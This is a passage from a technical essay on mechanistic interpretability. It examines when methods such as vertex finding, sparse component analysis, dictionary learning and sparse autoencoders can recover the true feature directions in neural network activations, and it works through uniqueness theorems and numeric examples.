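Two of those five processes cannot be generated by any hidden Markov model with finitely many states. One of them, the *Bloch Walk*, emits four different tokens and can be generated by a device with a single quantum bit of memory. Beliefs about a quantum bit fill a ball, with the states of certainty on its surface. The Bloch Walk uses only a flat slice through the centre, so its beliefs lie in a disc.

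As in a hidden Markov model, the belief is still a short list of real numbers, and each token still updates it by a matrix multiplication and a division, so none of this requires a quantum computer. But the matrices may have negative entries, and the numbers in the list need not be probabilities. In this wider class of processes, as Simplex explains, the states of certainty can overlap, and there can be a continuum of them.

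Every point on the edge of a disc counts as a corner here, because it is not a mixture of other points in the disc. A vertex method can only return some of the edge points that happen to be in the sample, and any rotation of them would fit equally well, as with archetypes fitted to a disc. Adding corners shrinks the error smoothly, so no number of corners stands out as the right one. For a disc of radius 1, the polygon through evenly spaced edge points misses the edge by at most 0.5 with three points, 0.13 with six and 0.03 with twelve.

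Neural networks appear to learn such discs. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained transformers and several kinds of recurrent network on the Bloch Walk, then fitted an affine map from the networks' activations to the correct beliefs. The similarities between pairs of fitted beliefs matched those between the correct ones with an R² of at least 0.99. When they instead fitted the beliefs of a conventional model that remembers only the last three tokens, R² was between 0.42 and 0.56. Untrained networks fitted poorly.

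The comparison with the conventional model is somewhat unfair, because that model's beliefs have about as many dimensions as the networks' layers, which makes them harder to fit with a linear map than a disc is. The poor result for untrained networks is more persuasive. Riechers and colleagues got a similar result for a process that no finite quantum device can generate, whose beliefs lie on curved arcs. They expect large language models to use such representations too, but their experiments cover only small networks and artificial processes.

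### Circles, curves and sheets

Language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argue that such a circle is a single feature with a two-dimensional value. They call a feature with several dimensions *reducible* if some rotation and shift of its values splits it into statistically independent parts, as with the latitude and longitude of a place, or separates off a share of the inputs whose values lie in fewer dimensions, as with dog breeds that each have their own direction. A circle is *irreducible* because its horizontal coordinate restricts the vertical one to two values, and no straight line contains many of its points.

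Real data rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues used two scores to measure how close a feature is to being separable into parts. One is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations, which is zero if the parts are independent. The other is the largest share of points in a narrow band around a line. To find candidates, they grouped sparse autoencoder latents with similar directions, then reconstructed activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, this produced separate circles for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century, each in the correct order. In Mistral 7B, it produced circles for days and months.

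An autoencoder tends to cover a circle with many latents, although the circle lies in a plane. If two latents spanned the plane, both would have to be active on most inputs. The sparsity penalty is lower with many latents that each cover a short arc. If only one latent is active at a time and their directions are evenly spaced, the worst squared error is 6.7% of the activation's squared length for 12 latents and 0.1% for 100. As with the corners of a disc, adding latents always reduces the error slightly, so the number of latents doesn't indicate the number of features.

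If only the seven days themselves occur, one at a time, the circle is a heptagon and a vertex method correctly returns the days. Seven points also fail the strict definition of irreducibility, because a line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the data. One could therefore describe the same activations as seven mutually exclusive features or as one feature whose value is an angle. Evidence that the model uses values between the days, or calculates with the angle, would favour the second description. Engels and colleagues report both. By intervening on the activations, they found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles for modular arithmetic with days and months. They also found that Mistral's circle of days represents time as continuous. Once intermediate values occur, the corners are again just the points that happened to be sampled.

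On other curves, a vertex method can miss most of the values. Prieto and colleagues mention work that found that language models represent integers on a helix. On an idealised helix that rises steadily and makes one turn every ten integers, 35 lies exactly halfway between 25 and 45, so it is not a corner. Of the integers from 0 to 99, only the first ten and the last ten are corners. As another example of one quantity's values being arranged in multiple dimensions, Shai and colleagues cite a study of how a language model counts the characters in a line of text.

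The same can happen with a surface. Fel and colleagues found that the early layers of DINOv2 store an image patch's position in many dimensions, and that a linear readout can recover the exact location. In the last layers, the positions lie on a smooth two-dimensional sheet. If the sheet were a perfectly flat square, a vertex method would return only the four corner patches of the 256 in the 16-by-16 grid. The two features worth finding would be the horizontal and vertical coordinates, which run along the edges of the sheet.

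Prieto and colleagues explain the circle of months differently. In their toy networks, each month is a separate feature that is either present in or absent from a passage of text. January appears in passages with December and February more often than with August. This pattern alone produces a circle in the first two principal components of the raw word data, without any network. The directions the network learned for the twelve months also form a circle. When the researchers gave the network more dimensions, the months' directions became perpendicular and the circle disappeared, but Roman numerals still had an ordered arrangement at the same network size. In these networks, the circle compresses correlated features that would otherwise have separate directions.

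The two explanations imply different clouds of activations, even if the twelve directions are the same. Suppose the directions are 30 degrees apart in a plane. If exactly one month is active at a time, the cloud has twelve corners, one in each month's direction. If any set of months can be active together, the cloud also has twelve evenly spaced corners, but each is the sum of six consecutive months and points halfway between the middle two. We therefore can't tell which explanation is correct from the number and spacing of the corners.

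Prieto and colleagues attribute only some circles to correlations. They distinguish *presence-coding* features, which record whether something is there, from *value-coding* features, which record a quantity such as an angle or a coordinate. To isolate value-coding features, they trained networks on two tasks in which no two inputs were correlated. One task was modular addition, and the other was to give the direction from one American city to another. The first network still arranged the numbers in circles, and the second arranged the cities as a map. The second network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the two directions for the map coordinates, and to 22% when they removed those two and kept the rest.

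Both explanations can be right, since correlations could form a circle that later layers then learn to use. The toy networks show that a circle in a plot is weak evidence for a two-dimensional feature. The interventions by Engels and colleagues are stronger evidence, but only for two models and for calculations with days and months. If months are presence-coding features, there are twelve single-source directions to find. If the month is an angle, the target is instead a plane in which every direction responds to several months.

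### Categories and hierarchies

Some categories do seem to form a polytope with the right corners. Prieto and colleagues and Fel and colleagues both cite Park and colleagues, who found that categories in language models form polytopes whose geometry reflects how general concepts contain more specific ones. These polytopes differ from the regular ones in toy models of superposition, which come from packing unrelated features into a small space.

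In a hierarchy, one corner can combine two features, because a dog is also an animal. Suppose that "animal" adds (0, 0, 1) to the activation, and that "dog", "cat" and "horse" each add one of the three person vectors from the prism. A text about a dog then has the activation (1, 0, 1), and a text without animals has (0, 0, 0). The hull of these activations is a tetrahedron, and a vertex method correctly returns its corners, which are dog, cat, horse and the origin. But the corner for "dog" is 45 degrees away from the vector that distinguishes dogs from other animals, and a text about an unspecified animal, at (0, 0, 1), lies at the centre of a face.

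In this example the general concept never appears as a corner, however often it occurs. Averaging the three animal corners still recovers it, and subtracting this average from the "dog" corner leaves (1, 0, 0). This requires knowing which corners belong to the same category, and it works only because the three specific vectors sum to zero. Otherwise, part of what the animals share could belong either to "animal" or to each species, and the activations would not determine which.

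### Factorisation with a known shape

Minimum-volume factorisation assumes that the feature values fill a simplex. *Polytopic matrix factorisation* replaces the simplex with another polytope, such as a cube for features that vary independently between 0 and 1. It searches for a matrix W and a set of feature values, with the values spread as widely as possible within the polytope. This can identify individual features where ordinary corner-finding would return combinations of them, provided that the polytope is the right one, the values spread widely enough within it, and the columns of W are linearly independent.

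The user has to choose the polytope in advance, and its symmetries limit what the method can identify. If the values run from −1 to 1, flipping the sign of one feature's values leaves the cube unchanged, so the data can't determine the sign of that feature's direction. If they run from 0 to 1, the data determine the sign only when the offset b is known. Otherwise, replacing each of a feature's values s with 1 − s, reversing its direction and adding the original direction to b leaves every activation unchanged. Superposition also rules out linearly independent columns, as it does for minimum-volume factorisation.

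For the prism, one would have to specify one variable with two states and one with three. A wrong choice may fit poorly, but in superposition it may also fit well. For example, three variables with two states fit the hexagon perfectly, and so do two variables with three states. Nobody knows the corresponding list of variables for a layer of a language model, and finding it is a large part of the original problem.

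## Using sparsity to identify directions: dictionary learning

Corner-finding uses only the outline of the activation cloud, so an activation that occurs on one input in a million counts as much as one that occurs on one in ten. Sparse methods use the cloud's density. If only a few features are active at a time, the activations, minus the offset b, concentrate on lines, planes and other low-dimensional subspaces through the origin. Sparse methods infer the feature directions from these subspaces. This can work even when there are more features than dimensions, and the features don't have to be at the corners.

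### Where the activations concentrate

In the three-direction example, features that vary independently between 0 and 1 fill a hexagon, which is the same for W and −W. If each feature is instead active on only 5% of inputs, about 95% of the nonzero activations have a single active feature and fall on three spokes running from the origin to w1, w2 and w3. Under −W, the spokes would point the opposite way. Inputs with two active features of varying strength spread over the areas between the spokes.

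The directions −w1, −w2 and −w3 can still reconstruct every activation, because w1 is the sum of −w2 and −w3. But the reconstruction requires more active features. The table gives the smallest number required when each feature is either 0 or 1.

| Activation | Share of inputs | Active features with W | Active features with −W |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1, w2 or w3 | 13.5% | 1 | 2 |
| −w1, −w2 or −w3 | 0.7% | 2 | 1 |
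| zero | 85.8% | 0 | 0 |

On average, W needs 0.15 active features per input and −W needs 0.28, so a search for the sparser explanation selects W. This depends on the features being sparse. If each were active on half of the inputs, W and −W would be equally sparse, and if each were active on more than half, the search would select −W.

### Waiting for one source at a time

Signal processing has used sparsity to separate recordings with more sources than microphones. Even a known mixing matrix has no inverse in that case, so separation methods first estimate the directions and then recover the sources. *Sparse component analysis* estimates the directions from the moments when one source is alone or much louder than the rest.

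With two microphones, the ratio of the two readings stays constant while only one source is active. For example, the successive readings (−0.1, 0.17), (−0.3, 0.52) and (−0.2, 0.35) all lie along w2. If a second source were also active and varied independently, the ratio would drift. The method in Woolfson (2018), *Extraction of Uncorrelated Sparse Sources from Signal Mixtures using a Clustering Method*, looks for stretches of time when the ratio is constant and combines several of them to reduce the effect of noise. *Underdetermined source separation using a sparse STFT framework* (2017) describes a related approach that clusters the directions using a local measure of confidence that only one source is present. The clustering can use ordinary k-means or group angles, as *Comparison of Clustering Methods for Extraction of Uncorrelated Sparse Sources* (2021) notes. *A Unified Approach to Sparse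 Signal Processing* (2009) outlines how linear programming can recover the sources once the directions are known. If the sources overlap too much in time, a Fourier or wavelet transform may make them sparser.

Detection is the fragile step. On Woolfson's data, his method was the best of four methods on clean signals when he chose its settings well, but it was very sensitive to those settings and more sensitive to noise than two of the others. Recordings also have an advantage over neural activations because a speaker who is alone usually stays alone for many successive samples, while the active features in a text may change considerably from one token to the next.

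Single-source inputs may also be too rare to use, as in the earlier calculation with 20 active features per token. The remedy is to look for subspaces instead of lines. Take four directions in three dimensions,

w1 = (1, 0, 0), w2 = (0, 1, 0), w3 = (0, 0, 1), w4 = (1, 1, 1)/√3,

and suppose that exactly two features are active on every input. No feature ever appears alone. But the activations fall on six planes, one for each pair of features, and the planes for the pairs {1, 2} and {1, 3} meet along w1. Some intersections are false: the planes for {1, 2} and {3, 4} meet along (1, 1, 0), which isn't a feature direction. One can tell them apart by counting, because three planes meet along each feature direction and only two along each false one.

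Finding planes is harder than finding lines. *Underdetermined Blind Identification via k-Sparse Component Analysis* (2020) searches for the subspaces with RANSAC, which fits a candidate subspace to a few randomly chosen points and counts how many other points lie close to it. When there are many active sets, a few random points are unlikely to share one, so the search takes much more computation as n and k grow.

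### Learning a dictionary

*Dictionary learning* doesn't look for lines or planes explicitly. It fits the directions, called *atoms*, and all the codes together. Given N activations h⁽¹⁾, ..., h⁽ᴺ⁾, it chooses W and the codes f⁽¹⁾, ..., f⁽ᴺ⁾ to minimise

Σ ‖h⁽ᵗ⁾ − b − Wf⁽ᵗ⁾‖², summed over t,

where each code has at most k nonzero entries and each atom has length 1. A common alternative drops the limit k and adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of each code, known as an L1 penalty. The fixed length matters there, because otherwise one could shrink the penalty towards zero by making the atoms longer and the codes smaller.

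The version with a limit k is NP-hard (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025, *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*). Practical algorithms therefore alternate between the two unknowns.

1. Start with a guess for W, such as random directions.
2. Hold W fixed and find a code for each activation separately. *Orthogonal matching pursuit* picks the atom with the largest inner product with the activation, subtracts the best fit, picks the atom that best matches what remains, and refits all the chosen atoms together. It stops after k atoms.
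3. Hold the codes fixed and change W to reduce the squared error, which is an ordinary least-squares problem. The K-SVD algorithm instead updates one atom at a time, together with its coefficients, using only the inputs on which that atom is active.
4. Rescale the atoms to length 1 and return to step 2, until the error stops falling.

The result can depend on the starting guess. Suppose the data are single-source inputs on the three spokes, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and that codes are nonnegative with k = 1. If the atoms start at 20, 100 and 260 degrees, step 2 assigns each spoke to a different atom and step 3 moves every atom onto its spoke. If they start at 100, 130 and 320 degrees, the procedure settles with one atom at 120 degrees, one at 0 degrees and an unused one at 100 degrees. No atom represents the spoke at 240 degrees, and further rounds change nothing because every atom has a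 negative inner product with that spoke. Moving the unused atom to the worst-fitted data point would fix this case.

A successful search finds a dictionary that reconstructs every activation with sparse codes. *Decomposing Activations into Features* (Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek, 2023), a survey of ways to find features, calls looking for any such dictionary the best idea in the literature for finding the true features when there are many. Whether this works depends on how many such dictionaries exist. People often confuse two kinds of theorem relevant to this question. One kind assumes that W is known and concerns whether each activation has only one sparse code. The other concerns whether the data allow only one W.

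### Is the code unique when W is known?

The *spark* of W is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. If every code has at most k nonzero entries, codes are unique exactly when the spark is greater than 2k. If two different codes give the same activation, their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries and W maps it to zero, so some set of at most 2k columns is linearly dependent. Conversely, if 2k or fewer columns are linearly dependent, we can split the coefficients of that dependence into two groups of at most k. One group and the negative of the other are then two different codes for the same activation.

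*A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) states that when there are more features than dimensions, the spark lies between 2 and d + 1. It equals d + 1 when every set of d columns is linearly independent, and *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations* (2010) notes that codes with up to d/2 active features are then unique. In a plane, this guarantees uniqueness only for k = 1. Uniqueness fails for k = 2 in the three-direction example, because (1, 0) can be written either as feature 1 with value 1 or as features 2 and 3, each with value −1.

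Requiring values to be nonnegative can raise the limit. It makes codes with at most two active features unique for those three directions, but it doesn't help for the pentagon. There, the neighbours of w1 add up to 0.62 w1, so feature 1 at value 0.62 produces the same activation as its two neighbours at value 1. Spark alone therefore doesn't determine when nonnegative codes are unique. *Equivalence and Strong Equivalence between Sparsest and Least ℓ1-Norm Nonnegative Solutions* (Zhao, 2013) gives a matrix property that exactly characterises when minimising the sum of the values recovers every k-sparse nonnegative code.

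Sometimes nonnegativity is enough to determine the code without searching for a sparse one. *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System* (2010) proves that, for some matrices of zeros and ones, a sufficiently sparse code is the only nonnegative one that fits. The columns of such matrices all lie on one side of a hyperplane through the origin. When feature directions surround the origin, nonnegativity can't determine the code, because some positive combination of features adds up to zero, and adding its coefficients to any nonnegative code gives another that fits equally well.

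Computing the spark of a large matrix is itself NP-hard. The *coherence* μ, the largest absolute inner product between two atoms of length 1, is easier to compute. *New and Improved Conditions for Uniqueness of Sparsest Solutions* (2012) includes the bound that the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ, so codes with k active features are unique if k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. This test is conservative. For 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the Welch bound puts μ at 0.031 or more, so coherence can guarantee uniqueness for at most 16 active features, while the spark could allow 500. Shi and colleagues stress that this limits what coherence can prove, not what a decoder can recover.

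The standard condition for uniqueness is μ(2k − 1) < 1. Wang and colleagues give a looser condition, μ(k − 1) < 1, which does not guarantee uniqueness. For the three directions in the plane, μ is 1/2, so the looser condition allows k = 2, but (1, 0) has two codes when k = 2.

Spark also doesn't measure how close atoms are to being dependent. Two atoms one degree apart in a plane are independent, so k = 1 codes are unique, but swapping one for the other changes the activation by only 0.017, and a little noise hides the difference. The *restricted isometry property* addresses this by requiring W to approximately preserve the length of every sparse vector. Uniqueness requires only the lower bound, ‖Wv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2k nonzero entries. If γ = 0.5 and two k-sparse codes both fit an activation to within 0.01, they differ by at most 0.04.

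### Linear readout against sparse decoding

Random matrices have this property with high probability once d is of the order of k log(n/k), and the code can then be found by *basis pursuit*, which selects the code with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that fit. A single linear readout needs many more dimensions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that d of the order of k² log n is enough to read every feature to a fixed accuracy on every k-sparse input. They also prove that d must be at least of the order of (k²/log k) log(n/k), so the k² growth can't be improved much. With 100,000 features and 20 active, and ignoring the unknown constants, these expressions give about 170 dimensions for basis pursuit, 4,600 for the linear construction and 1,100 for the linear lower bound.

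The dimension grows with the square of k because interference from the active features adds up. If k features are active, each overlap has to be below about ε/k to keep the total error below ε, and fitting many directions with overlaps that small takes a dimension on the order of (k/ε)² log n. For the lower bound, Garg and colleagues also had to rule out readouts that don't point along the feature directions. They consider the n-by-n matrix of each readout's response to each feature, which has rank at most d. A low-rank matrix with ones on its diagonal must have large entries elsewhere. If d is too small, some readout has a large response to so many other features that an input with k of them active makes that readout inaccurate. Adding a bias and an activation function to the readout doesn't change the conclusion much.

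These are guarantees for every k-sparse input. For random inputs, the ReLU readout that Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse copes with far more active features.

Garg and colleagues also show that the best direction for reading a feature need not be the direction that the feature adds. If "cat" adds (1, 0) and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8), the readout (1, −0.75) gives exactly 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", but it is 37 degrees away from the direction that "cat" adds. Someone looking for single-source directions has to know which of the two a method returns, and dictionary learning returns the directions that features add.

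The sparse decoder also needs the right constraints. In the three-direction example, features 1 and 2 at value 1 give −w3. If basis pursuit allows negative values, it returns feature 3 at −1, because that code has a smaller sum of absolute values. Restricting it to nonnegative values recovers the correct code. Inner products gave only half the true values for this code.

### Is W itself unique?

A W with a large enough spark guarantees unique codes, but a different W may also fit the data. Whether one does depends partly on which sets of features are active together. For example, suppose W has four perpendicular directions in four dimensions, and two features are active on every input. If only the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4} occur, the activations lie in two planes, and any two non-parallel directions in each plane can reconstruct the data there with two signed coefficients. If {2, 3} and {4,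 1} also occur, and the values vary enough, each feature direction is the intersection of two planes, and the original four directions are the only solution.

Wang and colleagues overlook this condition. They conclude in Theorem 3.1 that a perfect minimiser of their loss must recover W, based on the spark of W, nonnegative codes and an ordering of features by frequency. As stated, the theorem also covers data in which some feature is never active, but no method could recover that feature's direction.

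*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) gives conditions under which sparse samples determine the dictionary, up to the order and scaling of its atoms. For k = 1, n samples are enough if each contains a different feature alone. Any other dictionary of n atoms that explains these samples with one atom each must contain a multiple of every w_i. Two features can't share an atom because their directions aren't parallel, so the atoms match the features one to one.

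For larger k, their proof uses the fact that all activations from one active set lie in the same k-dimensional subspace. If there are enough of these activations, a rival dictionary must use the same k atoms for at least k of them, so those atoms span the same subspace. A combinatorial argument then shows that if all the subspaces match, the individual directions do too. When W is fixed and has a spark above 2k, k + 1 random samples from every possible active set are enough with probability one. The rival dictionary does not need a large spark, but it must have the same n and k.

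| Features n | Active features k | Possible active sets | Sufficient samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| 100 | 3 | 161,700 | 646,800 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 4 × 10⁸¹ | 9 × 10⁸² |

No one could collect the samples in the last row, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that W can be identified for a language model. Those samples are sufficient but not necessary, as the example with four pairs instead of six suggests. The theorem does show that sparsity can identify W in principle, even without pure observations. Unique coding isn't strictly required either. The four directions in three dimensions have a spark of 4, so some codes with two active features are ambiguous. For example, (1, 1, 0) is both w1 + w2 and √3 w4 − w3. The six planes still determine all four directions.

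For a real layer, n and k are unknown. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, let the competing dictionary differ in both. They assume nonnegative codes, the lower isometry condition for both dictionaries, and data in which every set of k features occurs in richly varied proportions. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary can reconstruct the data exactly with fewer than k active atoms per input, and any dictionary with fewer than n atoms must use at least 2k on some input. The true dictionary is therefore a natural stopping point in a search over sizes. But the condition on the data is hard to meet, since many features of real text exclude one another.

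They also study dictionaries that are too small and reconstruct only approximately, as is usual in practice. A near-optimal dictionary with m atoms approximately recovers every feature whose frequency exceeds, by a constant factor, the summed frequencies of all features outside the m most common. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i², this guarantees recovery of on the order of √m features. Their simulations recovered a much larger share. The theorem assumes that k is correct and that, for any two features, each is active without the other on at least a fixed share of the inputs where it occurs.

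### Features that always occur together

Some form of that last requirement is unavoidable. If features 1 and 2 always have the same value, they contribute f_1(w1 + w2) to every activation, so the data depend only on the sum of the two directions. Replacing w1 and w2 with w1 + v and w2 − v, for any v, leaves every activation unchanged. A reconstruction objective depends only on the activations and the fit, so it can't distinguish the true pair from the others, and the sparsest solution is a single atom along w1 + w2.

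Even when the two values vary independently, dictionary learning may not recover their directions. Suppose the directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and both values always lie between 1 and 2. The atoms (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), rescaled to length 1, also reconstruct every activation with two nonnegative coefficients. An L1 penalty favors these mixed atoms, because atoms that point closer to the data need smaller coefficients. For the activation (1.5, 1.5), the coefficients sum to 3 with the true directions and about 2.24 with the mixed ones. Separating the features requires inputs on which one of them is absent.

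Hierarchies are a one-sided case, since a text about a labrador is always about a dog, but not the reverse. Write p for the parent feature and c for the child. Peng and colleagues use the identity

f_p w_p + f_c w_c = (f_p + λf_c) w_p + f_c (w_c − λw_p),

which holds for any λ. If λ is zero or positive, the new values are nonnegative and are active on exactly the same inputs as the old ones. The data thus settle when each feature is active but leave the child's direction uncertain by a multiple of the parent's. With λ = −1 and equal values, the parent's coefficient becomes zero whenever the child is active. The new code is sparser, and its parent atom no longer responds to labradors.

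### What an optimal dictionary must look like

The uniqueness theorems assume that a sparse W generated the data. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) drops this assumption and examines what properties any solution of the L1 problem must have, whatever the data. At a local optimum, no small change to the codes can lower the loss while keeping them nonnegative, and this restricts which atoms can coexist.

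For two atoms i and j, the condition uses the coefficients of j, shifted to have mean zero and rescaled so that the lowest value, which occurs when j is inactive, is −1. The range these values span on inputs where i is inactive must include minus the cosine of the angle between the atoms. If j is independent of i and has the value 1 on 10% of inputs and 0 on the rest, its rescaled values are −1 and 9. Their range includes every possible cosine, so the pair meets the condition at any angle. If i is "dog" and j is "labrador", j is always inactive when i is, so the only value is −1. The cosine would then have to be 1, which means that the two atoms would be the same.

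An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain an atom that is active only when another one is. It has to rearrange a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories, such as labradors and all other dogs. Such categories in a trained dictionary are not evidence that the network lacks a general "dog" feature, because the objective would remove that feature from the dictionary even if the network had it. A similar condition applies to what the dictionary leaves unexplained, so an optimal dictionary with an atom for "dog" but none for "labrador" must mix some of the labrador direction into the "dog" atom.

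Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on a sparse autoencoder trained on activations from GPT-2 Small. He found no violations among the roughly 14 million ordered pairs of 3,700 sufficiently active latents. Violations did appear when he applied the same autoencoder to other layers, to French and German text, or to code, so a dictionary can fail the test. Passing it shows that the dictionary fits its objective on the data at hand, but a dictionary of directions that mix sources could also pass.

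Beyond some point, adding atoms stops bringing an L1 solution closer to the true features. If two atoms reconstruct an activation, a single new atom pointing along that activation reconstructs it with a lower L1 penalty. In the hexagon, when features 1 and 2 both have value 1, using their own atoms gives a penalty of 2, while using an atom at −w3 gives a penalty of 1. With spare atoms, the objective favours a separate atom for every combination of features that occurs in fixed proportions. In the limit, there is one atom for each ray of data from the offset. If reconstruction is perfect, the best offset is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data.

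This seems to conflict with the result of Peng and colleagues, in which larger dictionaries recover more of the true features. The two results allow different dictionaries. Peng and colleagues' isometry condition excludes a dictionary that contains two atoms and a third along their sum, because the three are linearly dependent. They also consider only dictionaries with fewer atoms than there are features. Ordinary training imposes neither restriction. Dorrell's conditions, however, are necessary but not sufficient, and they describe ideal solutions, whereas a sparse autoencoder computes its codes with a learned encoder that adds errors.

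### Choosing the inputs

All these methods take the activations as they come. If one can choose inputs to a function and observe its output, other guarantees become possible. Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, studies functions of the form

F(x) = σ_1(v_1 · x) + ... + σ_n(v_n · x),

where n may exceed the dimension d and each response σ_i is an unknown function of one number. The algorithm can query F at any x and receives the value with a small error. It finds the directions v_i, up to sign and a chosen accuracy, and its running time and number of queries are polynomial in n, d and the other parameters of the problem.

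The algorithm relies on the Fourier transform, which rewrites F as a sum of waves. A response that depends only on v_i · x contains only waves that travel along v_i, so the transform of F is concentrated on n lines through the origin. The algorithm measures how much of the transform lies in each large region and subdivides only the regions that contain a noticeable amount, repeating this until it has located the lines.

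The guarantee assumes nothing about sparsity or the distribution of inputs, but it requires that each response have a bounded slope, that no two directions be nearly parallel or opposite, and that the error in the queries be very small. The algorithm can find a direction only if its response is nonlinear, because linear responses add up to a single linear function from which the separate directions can't be recovered. The sign is sometimes impossible to determine. For example, if every response is a ReLU and the directions are the three in the plane, W and −W give exactly the same function.

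The v_i are the directions that F responds to. In the "cat" and "happy" example, they correspond to the readouts, not to the directions that the features add. To apply the result to a layer, one would set the layer's activation to chosen vectors and observe a later output. That output would have to be close to a sum of responses that each depend on a single direction, but the later layers of a language model also combine features.

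## Sparse autoencoders: what they recover and how they err

Dictionary learning searches for a sparse code separately for every activation, which is slow when there are billions of them. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network trained to compute the code in one pass, and it learns the dictionary at the same time. Bricken and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues brought the method to language models in 2023, and a year later Templeton and colleagues applied it to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. All three groups found many latents that people could interpret, but they couldn't show that the latents had the right directions because nobody knew the models' true features. Later researchers studied whether SAEs recover the right directions, using theory and artificial data whose features they chose themselves.

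### From activation to code and back

An SAE processes an activation h in four steps.

1. Centre: subtract a learned offset b_dec, which corresponds to b in the additive model.
2. Encode: multiply the result by an encoder matrix and add a bias for each latent, which gives one number per latent.
3. Sparsify: set most of these numbers to zero. A ReLU removes the negative ones. *TopK* keeps only the k largest. *BatchTopK* applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others. *JumpReLU* keeps the numbers above a learned threshold.
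4. Decode: multiply each remaining number by its latent's decoder direction, add up the results and add the offset back.

In symbols, much as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write it,

z = σ(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec,

where σ is the function used in step 3. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z_1| + |z_2| + ...).

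TopK and BatchTopK limit the number of active latents directly, so they need no penalty and λ is zero. As in dictionary learning, the decoder directions usually have a fixed length of 1.

The penalty also shrinks the codes. If one latent has exactly the right direction for a feature with value 1, the loss at activation z is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the latent's activation is 0.9 instead of 1.

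Some latents become *dead*, meaning they are zero on every input. One common remedy is an extra loss term that trains dead latents on what the others fail to reconstruct. Another is *resampling*, which reinitializes dead latents in directions the autoencoder reconstructs badly.

The columns of W_dec are the candidate feature directions, while the encoder's directions are only readouts.

### What one pass misses

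A one-pass encoder can fail even when every activation has a unique sparse code. One example has three feature directions w1, w2 and w3 in the plane, 120 degrees apart, with at most two features active and no negative values. If latent 1 always gave the value f1 of feature 1, then whenever f1 is positive, it would equal the inner product of the activation h with the latent's encoder direction e, plus a bias. This requires the bias to be 0, e · w1 to be 1, and e · w2 and e · w3 to be 0. But the three directions add up to zero, so their inner products with e must also add up to zero, not 1. TopK and JumpReLU don't help, because they also either keep this value or replace it with zero.

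If the encoder uses the feature directions themselves, and features 1 and 2 both have value 1, the encoder outputs 1/2 for each, as before, so the reconstruction is half of h. An encoder with several steps can correct this.

One such encoder, built for an SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025), uses *matching pursuit*. It picks latents one at a time, as orthogonal matching pursuit does, but doesn't refit the coefficients of those already chosen. In the example, it adds 1/2 to latent 1, then 3/4 to latent 2, then 3/8 to latent 1, and so on. After four steps the values are 0.88 and 0.94, and they converge to 1 and 1, which refitting would reach in two steps.

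Costa and colleagues designed this encoder for hierarchies in which general and specific concepts have perpendicular directions, while concepts on the same level may overlap. They report that, on artificial data of this kind, it was the only SAE they tested that preserved both relations. It did much worse in the larger tests by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, where it reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. When they reduced the number of dimensions, which increases the overlap between features, it recovered the features even less well, but its reconstruction improved while that of the other SAEs got worse. They argue that a more flexible encoder can use chance overlaps to fit the activations with the wrong directions.

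Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, make three changes to a TopK SAE. They let latents take negative values, penalise overlap between latents that are likely to be active together, and replace the encoder with one that repeats

z_new = σ(S z_old + W_enc(h − b_dec))

five times, where S is a learned matrix. With suitable values, S removes the interference that the current code would produce. In the three-direction example, using the true overlaps and keeping only positive values, latents 1 and 2 both go from 0.5 to 0.75, 0.88, 0.94 and 0.97.

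Nelson and colleagues trained each SAE several times and compared the runs with one another, not with the true features. They used artificial data with 4,096 features in 768 dimensions and data from Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The table shows the effect of the multistep encoder when the other two changes are in place. *Code overlap* is the number of latents active in both of two runs divided by the number active in either. *Dictionary agreement* is the average cosine similarity of matched decoder directions.

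| Data | Encoder | Squared error | Code overlap | Dictionary agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | one pass | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.933 |
| Artificial | five steps | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Pythia-160M | one pass | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.858 |
| Pythia-160M | five steps | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.797 |

On the artificial data, the encoder was the weak part. The dictionaries from different one-pass runs already agreed well, and computing the codes with orthogonal matching pursuit instead of in one pass raised the codes' overlap from 0.487 to 0.913. An ordinary TopK SAE reached a dictionary agreement of only 0.606, but the artificial features could be negative, so it would have needed two opposite latents for each feature. Its lower score is therefore weak evidence about features that are never negative.

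On Pythia-160M, the multistep encoder reduced the error but made the runs less alike. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to training difficulties. Another possible explanation is that many different dictionaries fit real activations about equally well, and a more flexible encoder could lead to more of them.

### Absorption, splitting and hedging

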